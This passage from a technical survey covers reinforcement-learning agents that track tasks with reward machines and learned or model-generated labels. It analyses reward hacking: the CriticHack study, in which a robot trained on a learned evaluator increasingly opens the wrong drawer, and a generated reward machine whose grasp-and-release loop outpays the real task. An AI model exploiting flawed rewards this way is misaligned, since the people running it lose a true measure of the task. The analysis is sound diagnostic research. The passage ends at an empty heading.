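| Grid, avoidance | As in training: up to 2 sequences of up to 3 items | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| | Sequences of 5 | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| | 3 sequences | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.012 |
| FlatWorld, ordered | As in training: 1 sequence of up to 3 zones | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| | Sequences of 4 | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
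| | 2 sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance | As in training: 1 sequence of up to 2 zones | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |
| | Sequences of 3 | −0.207 | −0.175 | −0.250 |
| | 2 sequences | −0.185 | −0.152 | −0.299 |

These scores are average total rewards over five runs with 1,000 test episodes each. An agent can't permanently fail an ordered task, so scores on those tasks are also success rates. On avoidance tasks, violations subtract from the score, so 0.767 could mean anything from 77% success with no violations to 88% success with 12% violations.

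Learning the symbols instead of using true labels barely reduced success in the grid. On ordered tasks, the largest drop was in FlatWorld with two sequences, where success fell from 98.3% to 93.0%. The failure on FlatWorld's avoidance tasks is a problem with learning the policy, since the agent with true labels also failed.

Better grounding may explain only part of the large gap between the new method and the 2020 method. The new method also had progression and a pretrained encoder, and in the earlier letter-grid tests, a recurrent network without progression did badly on long formulas.

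The tests also cover only limited novelty. The unseen formulas are larger versions of the training formulas, with the same propositions and general patterns. Exactly one proposition is true at each step, counting an empty cell as its own symbol, and each depends only on where the agent is. A proposition such as "the box is lifted" would be harder to learn because it depends on the state of the box, not only on where the agent is.

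### How close this comes to the strict problem

Pannacci and colleagues' agent needs no labelling function of its own, but it trains on outside rewards, which in the experiments come from the true labels. Their method therefore does not solve the problem that Li and colleagues set, which rules out any outside reward.

After training, however, the agent can carry out a new formula without reward, true labels or further practice. Li and colleagues' agent can also carry out a new task without outside evaluation, but it has to practise first.

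| Method | Labels during training | Reward during training | Practice for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Learned from recordings | Self-generated | Millions of steps |
| Vaezipoor and colleagues; Jackermeier and Abate; Jackermeier and colleagues | True | Computed from the true labels | None |
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues | True | Computed from the true labels | Optional |
| Pannacci and colleagues | Learned from rewards | From outside | None |

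The two approaches seem simple to combine in principle. The agent would learn $\hat{L}$ from labelled recordings, practise on random formulas, progress them with $\hat{L}$, and reward itself when a formula becomes true or false. It would then meet the strict conditions and handle new formulas immediately.

A single bad detector would affect many tasks. If each training formula mentions three of five propositions at random, about 60% of the formulas would depend on that detector. Practising thousands of tasks would also take the agent to a wider range of states, so the recordings would need to cover more of the environment.

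Sparse rewards would be another obstacle, because an untrained robot in DrawerWorld would earn no reward on nearly every random formula that requires lifting a box. The primitive value functions could help by providing a potential for any formula without new learning. But computing that potential requires an automaton for each formula. Pannacci and colleagues found translating formulas into automata too slow to do during training, so they prepared a fixed set of formulas in advance. The grounder would also need a separate output for each proposition, as in Li and colleagues' work, because a box can be in a drawer while the drawer is open.

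A less ambitious version would keep the outside reward only until the grounder is accurate. In the grid, the grounder became accurate after about 1 million of the 20 million training steps, so the agent might generate its own rewards for the other 19 million.

Nobody seems to have tried either version. Jackermeier and colleagues mention learning the labelling function jointly with the policy as future work. The formula-conditioned cloning baseline in Li and colleagues used no outside rewards, but it imitated recorded behaviour instead of learning by trial and error. *RM-VLM* comes closest, since it labels one set of images and reuses the labels to compute rewards for different tasks. However, it learns the policies for those tasks from the relabelled data and doesn't test a policy on specifications absent from training.

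## Acting and learning when the labels may be wrong

When Li and colleagues' agent labels a cell "red triangle", its reward machine moves to the next state, and no later observation moves it back. An agent that trusts its labels this way needs a very accurate labelling function, because even infrequent errors accumulate over an episode.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a detector gives a false positive on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false positive in 100 steps is then $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. To keep that chance below 5%, the detector could give a false positive on only about one step in 2,000.

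In the three-triangle task, a false "red triangle" label on an empty cell moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, so the agent can earn the reward without reaching the red triangle. A missed detection does less harm if the error is random, because the machine stays in $u_0$ and the agent can step off the triangle and back on. Stepping back on doesn't help if the detector fails on every image of that triangle.

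False positives do the most damage early in training. About 4% of random 100-step episodes in GeoGrid really complete the three-triangle sequence. If the detector for each subgoal had a 1% false-positive rate per step, about 8% of episodes would complete it through false positives alone, twice the rate of real completions. A skilled agent finishes sooner, so it is less exposed to these errors. If it finishes in 30 steps, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%.

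### The machine state is hidden

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process whose state is the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ of environment state and true machine state. The agent never sees $u$ and may not see all of $s$.

The researchers prove that a better detector can't change which policy is best. The detector computes its outputs from observations the agent already has, so in principle a policy could perform just as well without it, although in practice a good detector makes the policy much easier to learn.

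Access to the true labels doesn't change the best policy if the agent observes the whole environment, but it can if part of the environment is hidden. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides which of two buttons gives a reward of 1 on every press, and everything looks the same to the agent either way. Without labels, the agent can only guess which button to press. If a proposition is true for heads and false for tails, the agent can use the proposition's true label to choose the right button.

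The researchers split the agent into two parts. A tracker estimates the belief over machine states, $\tilde{u}_t$, which gives a probability for each machine state. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, \tilde{u}_t)$ then chooses an action from the history and that belief. They compared three trackers:

- The naive tracker trusts each label. It puts all its probability on one state and updates it with $\hat{u}_t = \delta_u(\hat{u}_{t-1}, \hat{\omega}_t)$, where $\hat{\omega}_t$ is the most likely set of true propositions.
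- The independent tracker uses the detector's probabilities, much as a neural reward machine does, and treats errors at different steps as if they had nothing to do with each other:

$$\tilde{u}_t(u) = \sum_{u' \in U} \; \sum_{\omega :\, \delta_u(u', \omega) = u} \tilde{u}_{t-1}(u') \, \Pr(\omega \mid h_t).$$

- The history tracker is a recurrent network that predicts the machine state directly from the whole history. It trains on recordings labelled with the true machine state at each step.

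### Digging for gold

A mining robot shows how these trackers differ. It gets a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot. Four cells hold gold, and two hold iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't reliably tell the metals apart, but it has an estimate of the probability that each cell holds gold.

Suppose the robot digs repeatedly at a cell with an estimate of 0.3. Either every dig there yields gold or none does, so the probability that it has gold should stay at 0.3. The independent tracker treats every dig as a new chance, and after $k$ digs its belief is $1 - 0.7^k$:

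| Digs at the same cell | Naive tracker | Independent tracker | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The naive tracker rounds 0.3 down to "no gold", which happens to be right because this cell holds pyrite. It fails at the other pyrite cell, where it rounds the estimate of 0.6 up to "gold" and, after one dig, records as certain that the agent has gold.

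The researchers didn't need to train a history tracker in this small world, so they used the independent tracker but let it update only on the first dig at each cell. A robot that digs once at each of the two pyrite cells then has a belief of $1 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.72$. This belief is still wrong, but it is the best conclusion from the robot's estimates, and it gives the robot a reason to try new cells instead of digging again at old ones.

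The independent tracker also can't correct itself when evidence arrives late. Suppose an agent driving a car believes with probability one half that it ran a red light, then learns that the light was green. Its belief in a violation should fall to zero. But the independent tracker only moves probability forward along the edges of the machine, so if no edge leads out of the "violation" state, the belief stays at one half or higher. A similar example proves that no detector can make this tracker correct in every partially observable environment. The naive tracker has the same limitation because it can't express uncertainty. Only the history tracker can always be correct, given enough data and a good enough network.

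### What the agents did

The researchers tested the trackers in the mining world and three larger environments. In Traffic Light, a car must drive through a junction to fetch a package and then return home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses through. If it runs a red light, the penalty comes only when it gets home. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot can't see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of one of 18 colours and must touch the pillar of that colour before entering a portal.

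For each of the larger environments, they recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour and labelled them with the true propositions and machine states. This came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they also kept retraining the detectors on labelled data from the policy as it learned, so a shortage of data can't explain the failures there. They ran each method eight times.

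| Environment | Naive tracker | Independent tracker | History tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs at the pyrite cell with an estimate of 0.6 and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly at the same cells | Digs at several cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
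| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

Agents with the history tracker did about as well as agents with the true labels in all four environments. A recurrent policy without the reward machine made little progress in any of them.

The naive agent reverses through the junction because the light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation". During training, the agent received the true penalty only at the end of the trip, and the tracker's output was the same whether or not the car had run a red light, so the agent probably had difficulty learning that reversing led to the penalty.

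In Kitchen, the independent tracker makes the same mistake as with repeated digging. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, gives the tracker's belief that a chore is done after $t$ steps outside the kitchen as $1 - (2/3)^t$. After ten steps, that is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three, but the true probability that all three are done is 1/27, or about 4%. Opening the kitchen door carries a penalty of 0.05, so an agent that believes the chores are done has little reason to go in.

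The naive tracker is often wrong in Kitchen too. It rounds each 1/3 probability down to 0 and so starts from "nothing is done", which is true in only 8 of 27 episodes. But the direction of this error mattered more here than its frequency, because it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see what remains.

In Colour Matching, an agent can sometimes avoid the situations where its tracker is unreliable. On recordings of random behaviour, only the history tracker was accurate, because the labels are least certain near the distance at which the agent starts to count as touching a pillar. The trained agents drove closer to the pillar, where the label is clear.

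### These agents learned from true rewards

All of these agents trained on the true rewards, so the results don't carry over directly to agents that compute their own. The naive robot kept delivering pyrite even though the deliveries earned no reward. If it had computed its own rewards, each delivery would have earned 1, and nothing in training would have discouraged this behavior. The researchers list learning without true rewards as future work.

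The history tracker could be used with self-generated rewards. Its training data must include the true machine states, which a program can compute by running a new reward machine over the recorded labels, without any new labelling. But the recordings must cover every machine state. In DrawerWorld, no recording shows the robot lifting one box and then another, so a tracker for Pickup-Each-Box would have no examples of the later states. The naive and independent trackers need only detectors for single propositions, which work with any specification. Using the history tracker, the most accurate one, therefore loses much of the advantage of learning symbols instead of whole tasks.

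### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, addresses a harder problem in which nobody gives the agent the reward machine. The agent knows the propositions and has a noisy sensor for each, with known error rates. It also learns with certainty whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither, for example from a human supervisor. The method alternates between training a policy and improving the machine:

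1. The agent acts using an independent tracker and stores the probability of each proposition at each step.
2. A program turns each stored episode into ten definite ones by random draws. If the coffee sensor's reading gives a probability of 0.65, about six or seven of the ten will include coffee at that step.
3. A logic-learning program called ILASP searches for a machine that explains the outcomes. It adds a penalty for every example that the machine gets wrong and another for the machine's length, so it can ignore a few strange examples instead of adding states to explain them.
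4. When the belief at the end of episodes disagrees too much with the true outcomes, ILASP learns a new machine, and the policy starts again from scratch.

The agent computes its reward from the belief. If $u_A$ is the machine state for success and $u_R$ the one for failure, the reward is

$$r_t = \big(\tilde{u}_t(u_A) - \tilde{u}_{t-1}(u_A)\big) - \big(\tilde{u}_t(u_R) - \tilde{u}_{t-1}(u_R)\big).$$

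Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure, apart from any belief at the start. Training on them is closer to self-generated reward than training on true rewards is, and any action that wrongly raises the belief in success earns a reward.

Parac and colleagues tested sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A sensor with a confidence of 0.8 can still be wrong on very few steps, because confidence is the share of its detections that are correct. If a proposition is true in only one of 108 cells, the sensor has to be right on about 99.8% of steps to reach 0.8. In most experiments, only the sensor for the first subgoal was noisy.

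The tests used three tasks in an office gridworld and three in WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. Prob-IRM solved nearly all of them and usually reached performance close to that of an agent with a hand-written machine, though it took longer. The exception was a task with four locations to visit in order, where performance fell at a confidence of 0.8 because of one difficult set of maps. An older method that learns machines without allowing for noise did well in the office with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. A recurrent policy failed all the office tasks. The paper doesn't specify whether the reported returns come from the true outcomes or from the agent's belief.

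In some additional tests at a confidence of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. Longer sequences give ILASP fewer successful episodes without sensor errors to learn from, and its searches take longer. In the four-location task at this noise level, the searches took 27% of the running time on average and up to 75%.

In another test, the researchers replaced the artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for the mail room. Neither Prob-IRM nor the agent with the hand-written machine reached its usual performance. This is probably the most relevant result for an agent with a learned labelling function. It suggests that an agent with weak detectors performs worse even when it has a correct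 machine and keeps a belief over the machine's states.

When every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the hand-written machine. The hand-written machine has a direct edge from start to success for the case where coffee and the office appear together. The noisy sensors gave this edge a small probability at each step, which accumulated in the agent's belief until the episode ended too early. In the machine that Prob-IRM learned, less probability reached the success state.

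An earlier version, described in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), stored its policy in a table and could handle only gridworlds. When every sensor was noisy, it worked reliably down to a confidence of about 0.75, but at 0.5 the runs didn't finish within 24 hours.

Both versions share the weakness of the independent tracker. In an example from the 2026 paper, the agent stays in one cell while the coffee sensor keeps firing. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 to 0.96, though it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues report that this weakness had little practical effect in their experiments. But their artificial sensors seem to make a new random error at each step, so the experiments would not show much about a detector that repeats an error on the same image.

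Prob-IRM can also leave out a necessary step that a person writing the specification would include. If the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, every successful episode includes both, and the shortest reward machine that explains the data requires only the office.

### What a second detection is worth

Suppose "the box is lifted" is true in 2% of steps. The detector fires in 90% of the steps where the box is lifted and in 5% of the others. After one positive reading, the probability that the box is lifted is

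$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27 .$$

Now the detector fires again while the box stays where it is. If its errors are independent, the 27% becomes the new starting point:

$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.9}{0.27 \times 0.9 + 0.73 \times 0.05} \approx 0.87 .$$

If the second reading only repeats the first one's mistake, for example because the camera image hasn't changed, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 27%.

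The independent tracker treats the two readings as two separate occasions on which the robot might have lifted the box, so its belief is $1 - 0.73^2 \approx 0.47$. This is too low if the errors are independent and too high if they repeat. The problem is bigger when the second reading is negative. With independent errors, the probability should fall to about 4%, but the tracker stays at 27% because it can't undo a transition.

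The starting probability also matters a great deal. If the box were lifted half the time, one positive reading would already give a 95% probability that it was lifted. *RM-VLM* therefore combines each detector's error rates with a prior that depends on the machine state.

For someone building such an agent, this suggests a few rules:

- **Measure whether errors repeat.** In the labelled recordings, count how often one false positive follows another. With independent errors, it would happen 5% of the time here. If it happens 80% of the time, a second positive raises the probability only from 27% to about 29%.
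- **Require several readings in a row if errors are independent.** With a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of three in a row somewhere in 100 steps is about 0.01%, compared with 63% for a single one. This works only for propositions that stay true for a while, and it doesn't help if the errors repeat.
- **Get a different view if errors repeat.** The robot can move its camera or come back from another side. Counting more frames of the same scene only makes it overconfident.
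- **Choose each cut-off by the cost of a mistake.** A car that can't see the light should treat it as red even if it is probably green. For "the task is finished", the agent should demand strong evidence, because that label ends the episode and pays the reward.
- **Remove edges that can never apply.** If coffee and the office are always in different places, a direct edge from start to success only gives errors a shortcut.

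## Replacing human labels with pretrained models

Keeping a belief over machine states helps an agent cope with wrong labels, but something still has to produce the labels. So far they have come from hand-written code, labelled recordings or outside rewards. A model already trained on huge numbers of images and texts has seen plenty of triangles and open drawers, so it may be able to replace all of these. Developers use such models in three ways:

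- The model scores progress on the whole task, with no reward machine.
- The model writes the reward machine and the code that detects its propositions.
- The model labels single propositions in images, and a reward machine tracks the task.

### Scoring the whole task

CLIP, the image model trained on captioned pictures, turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. A sentence that describes an image gets a similar embedding to it. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues proposed using this similarity as a reward:

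$$r_t = \frac{x_t \cdot g}{\lVert x_t \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert},$$

where $x_t$ is the embedding of the current image and $g$ the embedding of a sentence describing the goal. A second sentence, describing a situation short of the goal, serves as a baseline.

Creus Castanver and colleagues tried this reward on three tasks in MiniGrid, a family of gridworlds with keys and locked doors. The agent made no progress on any of them. They suspect that CLIP handles spatial relations badly and that MiniGrid's abstract pictures differ too much from CLIP's training data. A better image model would solve only part of the problem, because a single picture of GeoGrid doesn't show which objects the agent has already visited.

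Later methods score whole videos. Generative Value Learning (GVL), from 2024, shows a vision-language model the frames of an episode in random order and has it estimate how complete the task is in each. The frames are shuffled because models that see them in order tend to give later ones higher scores whether or not the agent has achieved anything.

Shuffling also hides the history. *RM-VLM* measured the effect on 200 perfect GeoGrid episodes in which the agent reached a triangle and then a circle. The rank correlation between GVL's scores and the true order of the frames was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, which made the history visible, and to 0.99 when *RM-VLM* used the model's labels to split each episode where the agent reached the triangle and scored the two parts separately.

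Splitting the logic into separate questions mattered less. For "reach a red object or a triangle", a single question gave a correlation of 0.93 and two questions gave 0.94. A reward machine helps here mostly by recording what has already happened.

### Reward models trained on robot videos

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained two models specifically to score robots. The models grade a video of an episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to create examples of failure. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a recording of a pepper going into a pot became a failed attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Without these examples, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

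On 2,831 test episodes, the larger model was off by 0.67 grades on average, the lowest error among 22 models. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. These general models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Errors also varied widely between datasets. For example, GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one robot dataset and 1.37 on another.

Lee and colleagues then used the grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials each:

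| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A grade at the end of an episode gives no feedback during it, but other models score each moment. Robometer learned from progress and success labels for individual frames and from comparisons between whole recordings. *ProcVLM* (2026) describes a model that lists the remaining actions and then estimates progress from that list.

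In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. They chose cases in which a robot looks busy without accomplishing the task, such as when it moves without having any effect, puts an object in the wrong place, or achieves something and then undoes it. The best final scores were good enough for choosing between recordings, but scores given during an episode correlated more closely with how far the episode had run than with the state of the task. No evaluator indicated when the camera had missed the view needed to judge the outcome. RoboReward was good at filtering finished episodes but the worst at detecting lost progress.

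### The wrong drawer

An evaluator that is good enough to sort recordings may still provide a poor reward for training. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's measure of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, within the margin of error.

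Robometer scores a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, little better than a coin flip. Anyone checking it beforehand would still have found it accurate, because it scores a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Most failures in that test are robots that barely do anything, which are easy to spot.

The explanation is a short piece of mathematics. Training of this kind usually penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point $\pi_0$. The best policy under such a penalty is

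$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\tau$ is an episode, $r(\tau)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Behaviour that scores above the behaviour it can replace becomes more common. The robot initially succeeded in about 17% of episodes, opened the wrong drawer in 14% and failed in other ways in 69%. Suppose the first two kinds of episode both score 0.6, the rest score 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula then gives 27%, 23% and 50%. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow at the expense of the robots that did nothing.

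Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of coloured cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked, but did not raise them in the other two. The drawer result also held on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training on Robometer in simulation.

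They fixed this without labels by redrawing each episode's frames before scoring it, with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot that trains in the real world would need another way to edit its video.

A labelling function can make the same mistake. If the detector for "the middle drawer is open" also fires for the upper drawer, the agent will learn to open either. But the proposition makes the mistake easy to look for, because one can show the detector pictures with only the upper drawer open and count the false positives.

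### Letting the model write the machine and the detectors

ARM-FM, the system from Creus Castanver and colleagues, uses the pretrained model before the agent's training begins. GPT-4o receives a task description and a picture of the environment. It writes a reward machine, along with a Python function to detect each event and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key".

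A language model turns the instruction $l_u$ for machine state $u$ into an embedding $z_u = \phi(l_u)$, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s, z_u)$ takes this embedding as input instead of the state's index. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so training on one helps with the other.

The detectors read the simulator's memory. The function for "has the key" looks up the variable that stores what the agent is carrying, and the one for "a door is open" searches every cell of the grid. The prompt lists the variables that the code may use. Generating the code saves a person from writing a labelling function, but the generated function needs the same privileged access as a hand-written one. Creus Castanver and colleagues note that a detector could also query another model, but they did not try this.

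Generated code needs checking too. In a task with two locked doors, the detector for entering the goal room tests whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, which a comment describes as an "example check". The reward machine gives 0.3 for entering the room and then stops, though it was also meant to give 1 for picking up the ball. If the ball is in that room, the agent always triggers the smaller reward first. Training probably worked anyway because ARM-FM adds the machine's rewards to the environment's reward for completing the task. Because it uses the environment's reward, ARM-FM doesn't solve the problem of learning without outside evaluation.

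People corrected several of the machines. One MiniGrid machine didn't account for the agent possibly dropping the key, and another had too few intermediate rewards. In Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark that DrawerWorld adapts, agents grasped the object but didn't move it to its destination until a person rescaled the rewards.

The Meta-World machine printed in the paper still has a loophole. It gives a reward of 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, but subtracts only 0.4 when the robot lets go and the machine returns to its first state. Each round of approaching, grasping and releasing therefore adds 0.2, so fifteen rounds add 3.0, more than the 2.9 for doing the task properly. The paper's proof that the extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged assumes that no loop has a positive total, so it doesn't apply to this machine.

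ARM-FM's agent nevertheless came close to the maximum reward on three long MiniGrid tasks, while an ordinary agent, an agent with a curiosity bonus and a language model choosing the actions all made no progress. In Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft, it learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, with no human changes to the reward machine. It also did better than an agent given only the final reward on most of the Meta-World tasks.

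In another gridworld, one policy kept a high success rate when trained on ten tasks at once. Removing either the embeddings or the machine's rewards made the policy perform much worse. The policy also completed a new task made of familiar subgoals without training on it, though the paper shows only one example of this. Each experiment had three runs, and no experiment compared the generated reward machines with a hand-written one. The results show the value of intermediate rewards more clearly than the quality of the generated machines.

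### Asking about one proposition at a time

If the agent receives only images, the pretrained model can label them directly. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* includes an early test of this with GPT-4o on Traffic Light, the driving gridworld. The researchers gave the model a picture of the grid and asked for the colour of the cell containing the car. They fed its answers to the naive and independent trackers on 100 recorded episodes of random driving. The trackers predicted the true machine state nearly as well as they did with a classifier trained on true labels. But the question was easy and the picture uncluttered, and the researchers did not train a policy on the answers.

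*RM-VLM* builds a complete method around such questions, using Gemma-4-31B, an open 31-billion-parameter model, both to write the specification and to label images. The experiments use GeoGrid and two harder environments. In OGBench-Scene, a simulated robot arm handles a drawer, a window, a cube and two buttons that lock the drawer and the window. In MiniWorld-Pickup, an agent with a first-person view collects boxes and balls in a 3D room.

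The model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes one set of propositions that the tasks share. Then it writes a reward machine for each task. If a task has independent parts, such as opening a drawer and opening a window, the model writes a small machine for each part and a program combines them. When the model wrote a single machine instead, it failed all 30 attempts on the three robot tasks whose parts can be done in several orders. When it wrote machines in parts, it was right in all 120 attempts with propositions from an expert and in 114 of 120 with its own. However, the researchers trained their policies with expert-written propositions and machines, so they never tested the whole chain from an English sentence to a trained agent.

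The model labels the frames of a recorded episode by answering a question about one proposition, such as "Is the drawer open?" The prompt includes one example image in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. In the robot environment, the model labels only every tenth frame to save time, and a program fills in the rest. In MiniWorld-Pickup, where each proposition is true only at the moment of a pickup, the model identifies the frame in which each object disappears.

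Asking a large model at every step of training would be too slow, so the researchers train a small image classifier to reproduce its labels:

| Environment | Model's precision | Model's recall | Classifier's precision | Classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 94.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | 99.0% | 97.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| OGBench-Scene | 78.9% | 85.3% | 81.5% | 86.3% |

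In GeoGrid, the small classifier is more accurate than the large model that labelled its training data. It can't memorise scattered mistakes, so it learns the rule behind the correct labels, but it also learns consistent mistakes because they look like a rule. In OGBench-Scene, the large model was at least 97% accurate on the locks and the cube, but only 75% on whether the drawer was open and 59% on whether the window was fully open. The classifier was 58% accurate on the window, where always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time.

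### From uncertain labels to a reward

*RM-VLM* keeps a belief over machine states, and its update has two ingredients that the independent tracker lacks. One is a prior $P(\omega \mid u)$, the probability that the set of propositions $\omega$ is true when the machine is in state $u$. The other is the probability $P(\hat\omega_t \mid \omega)$ that the labeller outputs $\hat\omega_t$ when the truth is $\omega$, which comes from the error rates for each proposition. The new belief is

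$$\tilde{u}_t(u') \;\propto\; \sum_{u} \tilde{u}_{t-1}(u) \sum_{\omega :\, \delta_u(u,\omega) = u'} P(\omega \mid u)\, P(\hat\omega_t \mid \omega).$$

Suppose the task is to reach any red object in GeoGrid. The prior gives each of the six objects a probability of 1/64 and an empty cell the remaining 58/64. The labeller finds 90% of true propositions and has a 5% false-positive rate. It now reports "red" but no shape. An empty cell would produce this label through one false positive, and a red object would produce it through one missed shape:

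$$\tfrac{58}{64} \times 0.05 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.037, \qquad \tfrac{2}{64} \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.002 .$$

The belief that the agent has reached a red object is therefore only about 0.06. If the labeller outputs both "red" and "circle", the belief is 0.84, because two false positives at once are unlikely.

The machines also contain extra states for physical requirements. The drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so a false "drawer is open" can't complete the task while the machine is still in a state where the drawer is locked.

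The reward is the change in how much the machine has probably paid so far. If $G_t$ is the true total up to step $t$, the agent receives

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[G_t] - \mathbb{E}[G_{t-1}],$$

with both averages taken over the belief. In the example, with a reward of 1 for success, the label "red" alone earns 0.06 and "red, circle" earns 0.84. If later labels contradict an earlier one, the belief can fall and the agent loses the reward again. When the belief is certain at every step, this is the ordinary machine reward. Prob-IRM's reward works similarly but covers only success and failure, while this one allows any rewards on the edges.

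A shaping term based on the values of the machine states is added to this. An optional second term uses GVL to estimate progress towards each proposition and combines the estimates with the same minimum and maximum rules that Li and colleagues used. The second term made little difference to the final success rates.

Like the independent tracker, the update treats the errors in successive frames as independent.

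### What the agents learned

In the main experiments, the agents learned offline from recordings labelled by the model. The researchers compared them with behaviour cloning and with two methods in which the same model judged the whole task, either by GVL's progress scores or by naming the frame in which the task was complete. The numbers are success rates, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Cloning | Whole-task progress | Whole-task success | Machine, model's labels | Machine, true labels |
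|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: Sequence | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Loop | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Logic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GeoGrid: Safety | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robot: close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot: cube in drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
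| Robot: cube in drawer, open window | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3D room: three boxes in order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3D room: all six objects by colour | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3D room: three balls, no boxes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3D room: ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

(Loop counts completed rounds, as a share of those completed by the agent with true labels.)

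The reward machine outperformed whole-task judging in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. Replacing the true labels with the model's labels barely reduced performance except in one task, closing and locking both the drawer and the window. The labels were only part of the problem there, since a different offline learning algorithm reached 92% success with the same labels, though it did worse on the two cube tasks.

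The agents opened the window reliably, which is odd because the classifier for "fully open" gave a positive label in about 38% of frames with the window open and in about 30% of the others. A single label is therefore weak evidence that the window is open, but the evidence may add up over many frames. The accurate labels for the lock may also have helped the agent get most of the way to opening the window.

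Keeping a belief seems to have helped the robot. When the agent trusted each label instead, success at opening the drawer and window fell from 98% to 59%. However, that agent also used simpler machines without the extra states for locks, so the belief may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers tested the effect of label noise directly by randomly flipping true GeoGrid labels. On Logic, with 2% of labels flipped, the agent with the full belief succeeded 79% of the time, the agent that treated its labels as correct 55%, and the agent with the independent tracker 0%. With 5% flipped, the rates were 52%, 16% and 0%. Each flip was independent, so the test doesn't cover a model that repeats its mistakes.

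### Where true labels still come in

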